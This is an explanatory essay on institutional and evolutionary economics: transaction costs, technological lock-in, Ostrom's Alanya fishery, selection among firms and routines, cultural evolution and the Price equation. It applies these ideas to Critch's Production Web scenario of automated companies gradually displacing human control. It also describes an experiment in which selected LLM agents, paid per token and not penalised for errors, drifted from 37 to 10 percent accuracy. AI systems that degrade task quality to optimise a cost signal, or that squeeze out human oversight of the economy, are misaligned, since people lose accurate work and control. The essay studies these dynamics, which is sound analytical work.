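North thought a rival branch of institutional economics took good rules for granted. Its leading figure, Oliver Williamson, developed Ronald Coase's 1937 question of why firms exist if markets work so well. Williamson answered in *Markets and Hierarchies* (1975) and *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (1985) that nobody can write a contract covering everything that might happen, and that some people will exploit the gaps. The danger is greatest when one side has paid for something of little use elsewhere.

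Suppose a supplier spends £1 million on a mould that fits only one carmaker's doors. Before signing, the carmaker could choose among many suppliers and the supplier among several carmakers. Afterwards the mould is worth only £100,000 as scrap, so the carmaker can use a gap in the contract to demand a lower price, and the supplier will accept almost any price that beats scrapping the mould. A cautious supplier will foresee this and refuse to make the mould, or charge more for the risk. If the carmaker owns the workshop, a manager can settle the dispute with an instruction. But employees have weaker incentives than an independent supplier, and managers cost money, so Williamson expected firms to buy standard screws and make specialized parts themselves. Kirk Monteverde and David Teece found this pattern in 1982 among 133 components at Ford and General Motors, which were more likely to make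 a part in-house if it took more engineering effort to develop.

The boundary of a firm therefore also determines who decides what a contract leaves open. Two separate firms must agree, but within one firm the manager decides. In Critch's Production Web, software negotiates deals faster than people can. If such software also made contracts cheap to write and monitor, Williamson's theory suggests that firms would buy more from one another and leave fewer decisions to managers. If it mainly made staff cheaper to supervise, firms would grow and whoever controlled them would decide more.

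Williamson's argument works best where badly organized firms lose business. North doubted that anything similar weeds out bad laws. Voters have little reason to inform themselves, they cannot easily measure what they get for their votes, and no court makes politicians keep their promises.

### How a technology locks in

North took his idea of increasing returns from the economists Brian Arthur and Paul David, who studied how one technology comes to dominate others. In Arthur's 1989 model, buyers arrive one at a time and choose between two technologies, A and B. Some naturally prefer A and others prefer B, but both groups also value popularity, because popular products improve faster and are easier to get repaired.

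For example, suppose a buyer values the technology she naturally prefers at 15 points and the other at 10, and each earlier buyer of a technology adds 2 points to its value.

| Buyer | Natural preference | Value of A | Value of B | Choice | Total users of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 15 | 10 | A | 1 and 0 |
| 2 | B | 12 | 15 | B | 1 and 1 |
| 3 | A | 17 | 12 | A | 2 and 1 |
| 4 | A | 19 | 12 | A | 3 and 1 |
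| 5 | B | 16 | 17 | B | 3 and 2 |
| 6 | A | 21 | 14 | A | 4 and 2 |
| 7 | A | 23 | 14 | A | 5 and 2 |
| 8 | B | 20 | 19 | A | 6 and 2 |

The eighth buyer prefers B but buys A, because A's lead of three users matters more to her than her own preference. Everyone after her will buy A too. If the buyers' preferences had been reversed, B would have won. When the two kinds of buyer are equally common and arrive in random order, each technology is equally likely to win, and it takes nine purchases on average for one to gain a lead of three.

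Arthur's process is agent-agnostic only in part. One technology will take over no matter who the buyers are, but which one depends on who happens to buy early. After lock-in, replacing any single buyer changes nothing. Critch's versions of the Production Web, by contrast, end the same way whether managers or engineers automate first. If automation works more like Arthur's model, the early choices of a few companies could send it down quite different paths.

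The better technology can also lose. Suppose all buyers are alike, and that A is worth 10 points to the first buyer and gains 1 point with every ten users, while B starts at 4 and gains 3. Every buyer chooses A, because B never gets any users and so stays at 4. After a hundred purchases A is worth 20 points, but B would have been worth 34 if they had all chosen it.

### The dispute over QWERTY

David's famous 1985 example is the QWERTY keyboard. Christopher Latham Sholes and his partners developed the layout for an early typewriter whose type bars tended to jam, and Remington began making the machine in the 1870s. Once people learned to touch-type, typists trained on QWERTY because most offices had it, and offices bought it because most typists knew it. August Dvorak patented a different layout in the 1930s, and David reported that in United States Navy experiments its gain in speed would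 cover the cost of retraining typists within ten days. He argued that QWERTY survived anyway because typists and employers made their choices separately.

Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed this story in "The Fable of the Keys" (1990). They found that the Navy had not compared similar groups of typists, and that Dvorak, then a naval officer, may have been involved in the tests himself. In a 1956 government study by Earle Strong, typists who retrained on Dvorak's keyboard did no better than typists who had the same extra practice on QWERTY. Most later ergonomic estimates put Dvorak's advantage at only a few percent.

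Their broader objection was that, in Arthur's example, an owner of technology B who knows it will be worth 34 points could sell it at a loss to the first few dozen buyers and earn the money back later. They therefore thought lock-in shows a market failure only if someone knew of a better alternative at the time and switching would have been worth the cost. David replied that path dependence describes how a process unfolds and does not imply that the result is bad.

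QWERTY is now weak evidence that markets get stuck with inferior standards, since the loss, if there is one, seems small. But Liebowitz and Margolis did not refute Arthur's mathematics, and economists still disagree about how often large, avoidable losses occur. The remedy Liebowitz and Margolis describe also requires someone who can profit from the better option. The owner of a keyboard design can recover early losses from later buyers, but a company that kept human managers to protect everyone's future would have no one to charge for that benefit.

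### A fishery run by lot

Elinor Ostrom, the political scientist who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics with Williamson, studied people who escaped such traps by making their own rules. *Governing the Commons* (Ostrom, 1990) examines common-pool resources, such as fishing grounds and pastures, where it is hard to keep people out and whatever one person takes is gone for the others. Many economists had assumed that the users would ruin such a resource unless the state took it over or someone owned it.

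About a hundred people fished from small boats off Alanya, on Turkey's southern coast. By the early 1970s they were competing for the best spots, and sometimes fighting over them. Members of the local cooperative then spent more than a decade trying out a system of lots. Each September they listed every licensed fisher, including nonmembers, and all the usable fishing sites, spaced so that a net at one did not block the fish heading for the next. The fishers then drew lots for the sites. From September to January, while the fish migrated west, each fisher moved one site east every day. After January the fish turned back, and the fishers moved one site west each day.

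According to SES Library's *Alanya Coastal Fishery*, a case file last revised in 2025, the fishery had 34 sites and 37 boats in 1983. The three extra boats drew blank lots and waited to be rotated in. If the blanks were part of the same rotation, each boat would have fished every site once in 37 days and had three days without a site.

The rotation also led the fishers to monitor each other. A fisher whose turn it was at a good site was certain to be there early, so anyone who had sneaked in would meet the person with the most reason to object. The others would support him because they wanted to be sure of the good sites on their own turns. The fishers settled the few violations in the coffeehouse. They deposited the signed list with the mayor and the police, but nobody had to pay an inspector.

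The fishers are interchangeable in this system, as long as they know the fishing grounds. Newcomers learned the names and positions of the sites as crew, or from family and friends, so a stranger could not simply take a place. The system also recovers from cheating. But Ostrom rated it "fragile", because nothing limited how many people could join. The case file reports that no later data have been found on whether it lasted.

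### Eight principles and how well they hold

Ostrom compared fisheries, forests, pastures and irrigation systems, some centuries old, and identified eight design principles shared by those that lasted. The principles are general conditions, so two communities can satisfy the same one with different rules.

Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010), in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, collected 91 later studies and coded 77 cases from them. They split each of three principles into two. In the table, a case fits a principle if the principle was present and the community managed its resource well, or if it was absent and the community failed to do so.

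| Principle | Ostrom's rating of Alanya | Cases that fit |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It is clear who may use the resource | No | 53 of 63 |
| The resource has clear limits | No | 29 of 42 |
| 2. Rules suit local conditions | Yes | 25 of 30 |
| Benefits match what each user contributes | Yes | 20 of 22 |
| 3. Users can help to change the rules | Weak | 36 of 49 |
| 4. Somebody monitors the users and the resource | Yes | 50 of 63 |
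| Monitors are users, or answer to them | Yes | 35 of 38 |
| 5. Penalties start small and increase | Yes | 25 of 36 |
| 6. Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply | Weak | 32 of 42 |
| 7. The government lets users make their own rules | Weak | 35 of 51 |
| 8. Larger systems are built from smaller ones | Not relevant | 34 of 51 |

Ostrom rated principles 1, 2 and 4 for Alanya as wholes, so each of those ratings covers two rows.

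The strongest result concerns monitors. Ten of the 28 failures that could be classified had monitors of some kind, but only one of nine had monitors who answered to the users. The results for government recognition and for layered systems are weaker, since in each case 13 of 20 failed communities had satisfied the principle.

These numbers need some caution. Most cases lacked information on several principles, which is why the totals vary so much. Communities may also adopt a principle because they have succeeded, since those that manage their forests well have more room to experiment with rules. Arun Agrawal and Ashwini Chhatre found that Indian villages with guards had forests in worse condition, probably because villagers hired guards after a forest had deteriorated. Other critics said that fixed boundaries do not suit herders in dry parts of Africa, who negotiate access from season to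 season.

Ostrom explained why the principles work by what users expect of one another. Many will follow a rule as long as most others do, and watching the others is the easiest way to check. Seeing them comply reassures users enough to keep complying themselves. A small first fine punishes the offender and also shows him that others are likely to be caught. The same feedback can run in reverse, because people cheat more when they see cheating go unpunished. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, faults recent scenarios of gradual disempowerment for including only feedback that makes the danger worse. Ostrom's fisheries and canals show that counteracting feedback exists, though people usually had to create it.

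Villagers' restraint in using shared forests does not always survive government interference. When the government of Nepal took over forests from villages, people who had limited their cutting began cutting without limit, because they no longer trusted that they would benefit from holding back. In 1978 the government began to return forests to village control, and replanting improved.

### Changing the rules as a remedy

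In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*, Critch describes preventing unsafe RAAPs, or bringing about safe ones, as a problem of mechanism design, which means finding rules under which self-interest produces the desired result. Alanya's fishers solved such a problem by trial and error, using a lottery to assign fishing sites. Kaivanto (2018) used game theory to show that lotteries like theirs can be fair and raise the total value of the catch.

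Two fishers can each choose a good site, where a lone boat earns 10, or a poor site, where it earns 4. If both go to the good site, their nets tangle, they quarrel, and each earns 3. If a coin toss assigns one fisher to each site, the one sent to the poor site earns 4 by obeying and 3 by cheating, so he obeys. Over repeated tosses, each averages 7. But if the other fisher were willing to share the good site peacefully and each earned 5 there, the one sent to the poor site would earn more by cheating. The rule holds without outside enforcement only because the fisher assigned the good site will defend it.

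In Ostrom's cases, the robust element is a rule that people enforce, so changing the rule changes the process. In Critch's Production Web, it is competition, which seems to have no author, though North's bazaar suggests that people partly shape it through rules. Traders compete both in the suq and at the fair, but different rules reward them for different skills. The companies in the Production Web likewise compete under laws on property, contracts and takeovers. If governments changed those laws, the companies could compete differently, as mill owners did under the Factory Acts.

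Mechanism design does not explain why anybody would adopt the better rules. North complains that game theorists describe when people cooperate but not how to bring those conditions about. Ostrom's evidence helps only partly, because the resource users she studied talked to one another, expected to stay for years and lived within a single country, and the largest group had about 15,000 members. She thought the more pessimistic models predicted well where huge numbers of users never communicate, as in the hunting of Antarctic blue whales. The companies and countries in the Production Web fall somewhere between these cases. Designers would also not have solved the problem that made Alanya fragile, because a country with loose rules can admit any company that stricter countries turn away.

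Antitrust law is one set of rules that a government could change. Gilbert, commenting as tkgilbert, suggested enforcing it against AI firms on new grounds but did not say what those grounds should be. He also did not discuss the difficulty that antitrust authorities usually try to increase competition, while Critch wants to reduce competitive pressure. Breaking up a dominant AI company could leave several rivals racing harder, and a ban on agreements between competitors could stop them from jointly slowing down. A useful new ground would have to distinguish between agreements that protect the public and agreements that only raise prices.

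Replying to a reader who had compared RAAPs with *The Narrow Corridor* (2019), by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, Gilbert said he did not know the book's argument in detail but suspected he would disagree with it. He was more concerned with the relationship between markets and states than with individual liberty, and he rejected the idea that Enlightenment values produce liberty automatically. But Acemoglu and Robinson reject that idea too. In their account, liberty lasts only while a strong state and an organized public keep each other in check. A Production Web that no longer needed the public's work or consent would therefore be a danger on their view as well as his.

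## Selection among firms and routines

Long before Williamson, the American economist Armen Alchian argued that business losses could shape a whole industry even if nobody in it understood why some firms did well. *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (Alchian, 1950) disputes textbooks in which every firm picks the action that will maximize its profit. An owner who can't foresee the future can't do this. Suppose one plan could bring anything from a loss of £20,000 to a gain of £100,000, and another a gain of between £10,000 and £40,000. The first has the higher average, but the second may turn out better, and nobody can know beforehand.

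Firms that make a profit survive and those that keep losing money disappear, whether the profit came from skill or luck. A survivor only has to be better than its actual rivals, not good in any absolute sense.

Alchian imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random, only one of which had petrol stations. An observer who knew which road it was could predict where the traffic would be without knowing anything about the drivers. If someone moved the petrol stations to another road, the traffic would soon be there instead, although no driver had changed course.

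Alchian applied this reasoning to wages. Suppose wages rise and every employer tells a researcher that he has not changed the size of his workforce. Firms that already used few workers per machine now have lower costs than their rivals and are more likely to survive, so the average firm comes to use fewer workers per machine. In Marx's example, a rival must copy the new method or close. Alchian's point is that the closures alone would be enough to change the average. An industry could therefore automate without any manager deciding to automate, provided that some firms were already more automated than others.

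Selection among firms doesn't depend on the owners' motives, but it does depend on firms differing, because a market can only select methods that somebody has tried. This limits how agent-agnostic the process is. If every firm were identical, none would have an advantage that could spread.

Alchian also warned against taking survival as proof of skill. He borrowed a game from the French mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins, and each pair stops when the two players are level again. At one toss a second for eight hours a day, about a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years. Similarly, a firm that has lasted a century may be the luckiest of many that started.

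### Friedman's "as if" and Winter's objection

In a 1953 essay, Milton Friedman used selection to defend the textbook theory that Alchian had criticized. He compared firms to the leaves on a tree, which are densest where there is most light, as if each leaf had worked out the best position. Firms, he thought, behave as if they maximized their expected returns. A firm might act from habit or by chance, but if it did what a maximizer would do, it would prosper and expand, and otherwise it would tend to lose resources.

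Blume and Easley (2007), in *Market Competition and Selection*, point out that in Alchian's argument a firm only has to be better than its actual competitors to survive. If no firm maximizes profits, selection cannot produce one that does.

Sidney Winter examined Friedman's argument in his doctoral thesis, which he published as *Economic "Natural Selection" and the Theory of the Firm* (1964). He built simple models of an industry in which firms grew or shrank according to their results. As he recalled in *Pursuing the Evolutionary Agenda in Economics and Management Research* (2016), whether Friedman's conclusion held depended on assumptions that Friedman had not mentioned, including that successful behaviour lasts and that other firms can learn it.

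Suppose a hundred bakeries set their prices by drawing lots every January. The ten with the luckiest draws prosper and open new shops. The following January they draw again, with the same chance of a good price as everyone else. The lucky bakers now own more of the industry, but its prices are no better than before. Selection can improve an industry's behaviour only if the firms that did well keep doing what they did, so that the behaviour spreads as they grow or as others copy them. This requirement is a stronger objection to Friedman, who allowed that firms might act by pure chance, than to Alchian, who treated imitation as the economic counterpart of genetic heredity.

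Successful firms also have to reinvest. Blume and Easley describe a model by Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner in which firms choose how much profit to pay out to their owners. A firm that maximizes the expected value of these payments keeps only a limited reserve, so a long enough run of bad years will bankrupt it. The maximizing firm is therefore not the one most likely to survive. In another of their examples, efficient firms change prices as they grow, which can remove the advantage that made them grow. The industry may then never stabilize, and inefficient firms can even drive out efficient ones.

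Hodgson (1994), in *Optimisation and Evolution*, reexamined the conditions that Winter had identified and questioned what "maximizing" means. These objections are compatible with Alchian's weaker claim that losses remove some kinds of firm and so change the average, but they mean that the surviving firms are not guaranteed to be the best possible.

### Routines as the thing inherited

Winter then looked for something in firms that lasts long enough for selection to act on it. In *Toward a Neo-Schumpeterian Theory of the Firm* (1968), he described a firm partly by its existing patterns of routine activity. He and the economist Richard Nelson developed this idea into a theory in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982).

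A routine is something an organization does repeatedly, such as the way a supermarket reorders milk or a publisher sets the price of a paperback. It can differ from the written procedure, since staff may take shortcuts or ignore the manual. Richard Cyert, James March and Herbert Simon, at the Carnegie Institute of Technology, had found that large companies set prices and output mainly by standard procedures and local negotiation, without comparing all the alternatives. In Winter and Nelson's theory, routines play the role that genes play in biology. Firms mostly keep their routines while results are acceptable and look for new ones when results are not. A profitable firm expands, using its routines on a larger scale, and rivals try to copy them.

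Hodgson and Knudsen (2004) use evolutionary theory's distinction between replicators, which get copied, and interactors, which survive or fail as a unit. If routines are the replicators and firms the interactors, a routine can outlive the firm that invented it. For example, a chain might go bankrupt after its competitors have adopted its method of managing stock. Theorists of cultural evolution also study how ideas and practices can spread without any firm growing or dying.

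The people in a firm carry its routines. Winter cites a 1994 experiment by Michael Cohen and Paul Bacdayan, who had pairs of people play the same card game many times. The pairs settled into regular sequences of moves, and Cohen and Bacdayan concluded that these routines were stored as procedural memory, the kind people use to ride a bicycle. Like the unwritten practices of a school, a routine can therefore be lost if everyone who knows it leaves at once.

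Teppo Felin and Nicolai Foss objected in 2005 that explaining organizations' behavior by their routines violated methodological individualism. Winter replied that he and Nelson had started from individuals, but from their skills and habits rather than their calculations. This answers the charge that routines exist independently of people, but it also means that a firm's routines are agent-agnostic only among people who have learned them.

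### Change by founding and death

The sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman thought organizations adapt much less than most theorists supposed. In *The Population Ecology of Organizations* (1977), they proposed studying organizations as ecologists study species, by counting how many of each kind appear and disappear. In this view, an industry changes mostly because new organizations replace old ones.

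*Structural Inertia and Organizational Change* (1984) explains organizational inertia as a product of selection. A bank's customers want it to handle their money the same way every time, and a court may ask it to account for a decision it made years ago. The bank can meet these demands only if it keeps reproducing the same structure, with settled roles, records and procedures, which makes it hard to change. Since customers, investors and courts prefer reliable organizations, the ones that survive tend to resist change.

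Hannan and Freeman meant this to apply to an organization's core: its mission, form of authority, basic technology and marketing strategy. A bank can open more branches fairly easily, but if it changes its core, it loses much of its experience and faces the same dangers as a new organization. Terry Amburgey, Dawn Kelly and William Barnett tested this in *Resetting the Clock* (1993) on 1,011 Finnish newspapers over nearly two centuries. Major changes raised a newspaper's risk of failure, but the extra risk faded over time. The finding supports the theory, though newspapers that were already in trouble may have been more likely to make such changes.

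The role of selection in productivity growth varies by industry. Lucia Foster, John Haltiwanger and C. J. Krizan found that in American retailing in the 1990s, almost all growth in labour productivity came from new shops that displaced much less productive ones. Many of the new shops belonged to national chains, which were in effect copying their routines from one town to the next. In manufacturing, Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan attributed about half of productivity growth between 1977 and 1987 to improvements within existing plants. Hannan and Freeman's theory therefore fits retailing better than manufacturing, though even in retailing the chains that opened the new shops were often old organizations.

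Weber thought bureaucracies last because officials and the public depend on them, and DiMaggio and Powell thought organizations grow alike because managers conform. If Hannan and Freeman are right, the organizations in an industry may grow alike mainly because unusual ones close. Persuading managers to think differently would then have little effect, but changing the conditions for starting or financing a new firm might change the industry a lot.

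### The replicator equation

Biologists use the replicator equation to calculate how the mix of types in a population changes, and economists can apply it to market shares. Let sᵢ be the share of firm i, gᵢ its growth rate, and ḡ the average growth rate of the industry, in which each firm counts in proportion to its share. Then:

dsᵢ/dt = sᵢ × (gᵢ − ḡ)

The left side is the rate at which the firm's share of industry sales changes. The share rises when the firm's sales grow faster than the industry's.

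Suppose firms A, B and C grow steadily at 10, 6 and 2 percent a year and start with 20, 50 and 30 percent of the market. The average growth rate is 0.2 × 10 + 0.5 × 6 + 0.3 × 2, or 5.6 percent. A grows 4.4 points faster than this average, so its share at first rises by 0.2 × 4.4, or 0.88 percentage points a year. B's share at first rises by 0.2 points a year and C's falls by 1.08.

| Firm | Growth a year | Share at start | After 10 years | After 25 years | After 50 years |
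|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 20% | 30% | 47% | 73% |
| B | 6% | 50% | 50% | 43% | 25% |
| C | 2% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 2% |

B does slightly better than average at first, but its share begins to fall after about five years. B has not changed, but A now makes up more of the industry, which has raised the average above B. C loses nearly its whole share, yet its sales are 2.7 times higher after fifty years than at the start. By Alchian's standard C is a success throughout, since it never makes a loss. A firm can lose almost all its market share without any crisis that would force its owners to act.

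The equation doesn't explain why growth rates differ, and the example assumes that they stay constant. If rivals copy A's routines, the difference in growth rates disappears and the shares stop changing.

### The saver who keeps 95 percent

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, used a calculation of this kind against Critch. Critch had argued that agents who only seek more resources tend to outcompete agents who also want other things, such as good relationships with their children. Christiano replied that the resource-seekers would win, but extremely slowly. If the average saver keeps 99 percent of income and you keep 95 percent, he wrote, your share of the world will fall by about half by the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold.

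If the growth rate of wealth is proportional to the fraction saved, and everyone earns the same return, the loss is smaller than he said. Let M be the factor by which wealth would multiply over the whole period for someone who saved everything. Someone who saves a fraction s multiplies their wealth by M^s. The economy saves 99 percent and grows 10,000-fold, so M^0.99 = 10,000, which makes M about 10,975. You save 95 percent, so your wealth multiplies by 10,975^0.95, or about 6,900. You therefore keep about 6,900/10,000, or 69 percent, of your original share.

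Christiano didn't show his working. On these assumptions, you would have to save as little as about 91.5 percent to lose half your share. His figure would also fit a different model, in which people keep 95 or 99 percent of everything they own each period and the economy takes about 17 periods to grow 10,000-fold.

| Your saving rate | Your wealth grows | Share you keep |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 10,000-fold | 100% |
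| 95% | 6,900-fold | 69% |
| 90% | 4,300-fold | 43% |
| 80% | 1,700-fold | 17% |
| 50% | 105-fold | 1% |

The correction slightly strengthens Christiano's main point, which is that small differences in saving matter only after an enormous amount of growth. He added that taxes usually transfer far more than this from high savers to low savers. But the effect compounds, so a saver at 50 percent keeps about a hundredth of their share. Whether that is a disaster depends on what the share is used for. Someone 105 times richer can buy plenty of food if its price stays the same, but may have almost no influence over what the rest of the economy does, and could be outbid for land.

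The same arithmetic applies when companies differ in returns instead of saving. If a company that keeps its human managers grows at half the economy's rate, it will also end up with 1 percent of its original share once the economy has grown 10,000-fold. Critch's stories involve companies that outpace their rivals in this way, so the savings example settles less than it seems to. He and Christiano would first have to agree on the size of the growth gap and, more broadly, on what AI systems acting for their owners would do.

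A second uncertainty is how many years selection would take. An economy that grows by 3 percent a year takes about 310 years to grow 10,000-fold, but at 30 percent a year it would take only about 35. Even if selection is slow relative to growth, it could therefore be fast compared with how quickly a parliament acts.

In theory, even a small difference in saving rates can determine who ends up with the wealth if it lasts forever. In Blume and Easley's model of an asset market, a trader who saves at the highest rate and bets according to the true probabilities eventually owns everything. In other models, rational traders lose out because optimists push up asset prices. Rational traders may then choose to consume more now and save less, which eventually leaves the optimists with all the wealth.

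### How strong selection is in practice

Competition does not remove inefficient producers quickly enough to make the factories in an industry about equally productive. Chad Syverson's review *What Determines Productivity?* (2011) reports that within narrowly defined American manufacturing industries, a plant at the 90th percentile of productivity typically makes almost twice as much as one at the 10th percentile from the same measured inputs. Plants that are more productive than their rivals one year also tend to be so the next.

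In *Misallocation and Manufacturing TFP in China and India* (2009), Chang-Tai Hsieh and Peter Klenow compared how much revenue plants earned from their inputs. Plants at the 90th percentile earned about five times as much per unit of input as those at the 10th in both countries, and a little over three times as much in the United States. They estimated that moving workers and capital to plants where they earned more, until the gaps shrank to the American level, would raise manufacturing productivity by 30 to 50 percent in China and 40 to 60 percent in India. Later work by Klenow, Mark Bils and Cian Ruane traced part of such gaps to errors in the data, so the true differences are probably smaller.

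Large productivity gaps can persist under selection, because new plants and new methods keep adding variety while closures remove it. Syverson's study of ready-mixed concrete gives better evidence that selection operates. Concrete hardens in the truck, so a plant can sell only to nearby customers, and each area is a separate market. Syverson found higher average productivity and fewer very inefficient plants in areas with denser construction, where selection is stronger because builders can switch suppliers more easily.

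The market also selects for profitability, which depends on demand as well as productivity. In *Reallocation, Firm Turnover, and Efficiency* (2008), Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson studied products that differ little between makers, such as cardboard boxes, white bread and petrol. They had data on quantities as well as revenue, so they could distinguish plants that made more from plants that charged more. These were often different plants, since efficient ones tended to charge less. Profitability determined whether a plant survived, and differences in demand affected survival more than differences in efficiency did.

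Suppose one bakery makes a loaf for 60p and sells it for 90p, while another spends 80p but can charge £1.20 because its shop is beside the station. The second is less efficient but earns 40p a loaf to the first's 30p, so if they sell the same number, it can better survive a bad year. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) reports a starker case with AI agents that answered arithmetic questions. When agents paid for the length of their answers but not for mistakes, accuracy fell from 37 to 10 percent over 25 rounds.

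In Critch's Production Web, the companies that produce fastest take over, but faster production would help a company win only as far as it raised profits. A company whose customers preferred dealing with people could keep its human managers for decades, though it would still lose market share if its rivals' profits let them grow faster. Forecasting the end of human management therefore requires estimating that growth gap, since a gap of a few percent and a gap of 50 percent lead to very different dates.

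## Cultural evolution and selection without intent

Researchers in cultural evolution study how skills, beliefs and habits change as people learn them from one another. For example, a bakery can copy its rival's recipe while both keep the same customers, and a village can keep a way of cooking long after the family that invented it has died out.

### Genes and culture

In *Culture and the Evolutionary Process* (1985), the anthropologist Robert Boyd and the ecologist Peter Richerson set out dual-inheritance theory, arguing that people inherit information through both genes and culture. People get genes only from their parents, but they can learn from teachers, friends or strangers and change their habits at any age. Genes and culture also affect each other. For example, genes that let adults digest milk became much more common where people kept cattle for milk.

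Bitter cassava, a root people eat across the tropics, releases cyanide. In *The Secret of Our Success* (2016), Joseph Henrich, an anthropologist who has worked with Boyd, describes how Tukanoan women in the Colombian Amazon prepare it. They scrape, grate and wash the root, and leave parts of it to stand for two days before baking them. Boiling alone removes the bitter taste but not all the poison, which may take years to make anyone ill, so a woman who skipped a step would save time and notice nothing wrong. Henrich concludes that the method built up over generations because people copied others faithfully, without knowing why it worked. Nobody watched this happen, so the evidence is indirect, but it is hard to see how one cook could have worked the method out.

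Copying people at random would not, on average, make a good method more common. In dual-inheritance theory, practices spread because people are selective about whom they copy. One such tendency is payoff bias, copying people who do well. Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, simulate it with a standard formula. Person i meets person k at random and adopts k's way of doing things with probability

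1 / (1 + e^(−δ(Pₖ − Pᵢ)))

where P is each person's payoff and δ is how strongly payoffs influence copying. If δ is 0.1 and k earns 10 points more than i, the probability is 73 percent. If k earns 10 points less, it is 27 percent.

People often can't see how well a method works, so they may copy someone whom others respect. Henrich and Francisco Gil-White called this prestige bias in 2001. A young hunter might copy both a famous hunter's arrows and his prayers because he can't tell which matters. Useless or harmful habits can spread this way along with good ones.

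People may also copy the majority more often than they would if each copied one person at random. Suppose each newcomer to a village looks at three people and follows the majority. If 80 percent of the villagers bury their dead and the rest cremate them, the chance that a newcomer will choose burial is 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2, or about 90 percent. Once newcomers have replaced the whole village, burial rises to 90 percent, and after another replacement to 97 percent. This conformity bias is a control loop in Critch's sense, and it works even though every villager has been replaced. But it favors whichever practice is in the majority. If a disaster cut burial to 40 percent, it would fall to 35 percent in the next generation.

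Jansson (2026), in *The dynamics of cultural systems*, notes evidence from psychology that children may learn these biases from the people around them instead of being born with them. If so, newcomers from elsewhere might copy differently, and the loop would depend partly on who they were. Jansson also argues that connected practices spread together. Until 1967, Swedes drove on the left in mostly imported cars with the steering wheel on the left, which made it harder to see when overtaking. A driver who copied the French and kept right would have risked a crash, so the country had to change the rule for everyone at once.

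### The Price equation

In 1970 George Price, an American working in London on the mathematics of evolution, published an equation that separates the effect of who gets copied from the effect of changes made in copying. It can describe genes, recipes or business routines:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w × Δz) / w̄

Here z is a measurable trait of each person, w is the number of learners who copy that person, and bars mark averages. Cov is the covariance, which is positive when people with a higher z attract more learners. E is the average over the original group, and Δz is the difference between a learner's trait and the trait of the person they copied. The left side is the change in the average trait from one generation to the next. The covariance term represents selection, and the other term represents transmission.

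Suppose four cooks soak a root for different numbers of days, and each learner soaks it for half a day less than the cook who taught them.

| Cook | Days of soaking (z) | Learners (w) | Learners' days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 0 | none |
| Bea | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Carla | 3 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Dora | 4 | 2 | 3.5 each |

On average, the cooks soak the root for 2.5 days and have one learner each. The selection term is (0 + 2 + 3 + 8)/4 − 2.5 × 1, or +0.75 days, because the more careful cooks have more learners. The transmission term is −0.5 days, because every learner soaks the root for half a day less than their teacher. The average therefore rises by 0.25 days to 2.75, which matches the learners' figures. If every learner had cut a whole day, the average would have fallen by 0.25 days, even though the most careful cook would still have had the most learners.

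Price's equation also makes Winter's objection to Friedman precise. When bakeries draw a new price at random each January, selection favours those with lucky draws, but the new draw cancels the gain through the transmission term. The equation is true of any population by definition, so a researcher can't use it to make a forecast without also explaining why some people attract more learners and how learners change what they copy.

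### How poor research methods spread

"The Natural Selection of Bad Science" (2016), by Paul Smaldino and Richard McElreath, gives such an explanation for why weak research methods had lasted through decades of complaints. In its simulation, each laboratory has a level of effort. More effort reduces false positives (results that appear to show an effect when there is none) but takes time. Positive results get published, and laboratories that publish more are more likely to train people who start laboratories of their own. Each new laboratory inherits the methods of the one that trained its founder, with small random changes.

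In their main setup, one in ten hypotheses is true, and a laboratory has an 80 percent chance of detecting a true one. Their formulas give the figures below for laboratories' starting level of effort and for the lowest possible level.

| | Effort of 75 | Effort of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| New hypotheses tested per period | 0.63 | 1 |
| Chance that a false hypothesis looks true | 5% | 67% |
| Positive results per period | 0.08 | 0.68 |
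| Share of those results that are false | 36% | 88% |

In Smaldino and McElreath's simulation, a hasty laboratory publishes almost nine times as much as a careful one. Students learn the methods of successful supervisors and pass them on. Over many generations, effort falls to its minimum and false findings become the norm, though no one cheats or even knows that the methods are getting worse. Letting laboratories repeat one another's studies and penalizing those whose findings fail to replicate slows the decline but doesn't stop it.

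In this model, appointing one careful laboratory director does little, because fewer people will train under her. Changing the rewards works better. In a later simulation with Matthew Turner and Pablo Contreras Kallens (2019), Smaldino found that false discoveries fell if funders chose at random among proposals that met a standard of rigour. Universities already select researchers through hiring, so they could also change what they reward.

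The evidence that real science works like the model is weaker. Smaldino and McElreath collected reviews of statistical power (the chance that a study will detect a real effect) in the social and behavioural sciences. The power to detect small effects averaged about 24 percent and had not improved in half a century. Selection for publications would explain this, but so would the cost of recruiting more participants. Distinguishing the two explanations would require following laboratories to see whether the careless ones train more future directors.

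### A simulated market of AI agents

Pilgrim and colleagues tested selection directly in an experiment where they could rule out strategy. Each run had 20 agents, all using the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6. The agents differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before a task. In each of 25 rounds they all got the same problem, which was to multiply two pairs of five-digit numbers and subtract one product from the other.

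Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer. In the accuracy market, a wrong answer cost 500 units. In the token market, errors cost nothing, but each output token (a piece of text about as long as a short word) cost one unit. An agent whose balance fell below zero dropped out. To replace it, the program picked one of the five most profitable survivors and had the same model rewrite that agent's prompt "with variation". No agent knew the payment rules, got any feedback or remembered earlier rounds, so none could have planned its behaviour.

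At the start, the average agent in either market lost just over 200 units a round, enough to bankrupt it in about five rounds. After 25 rounds, the two populations were very different.

| Condition | Accuracy, first round | Accuracy, last round | Tokens, first round | Tokens, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy market | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Token market | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| Neutral | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

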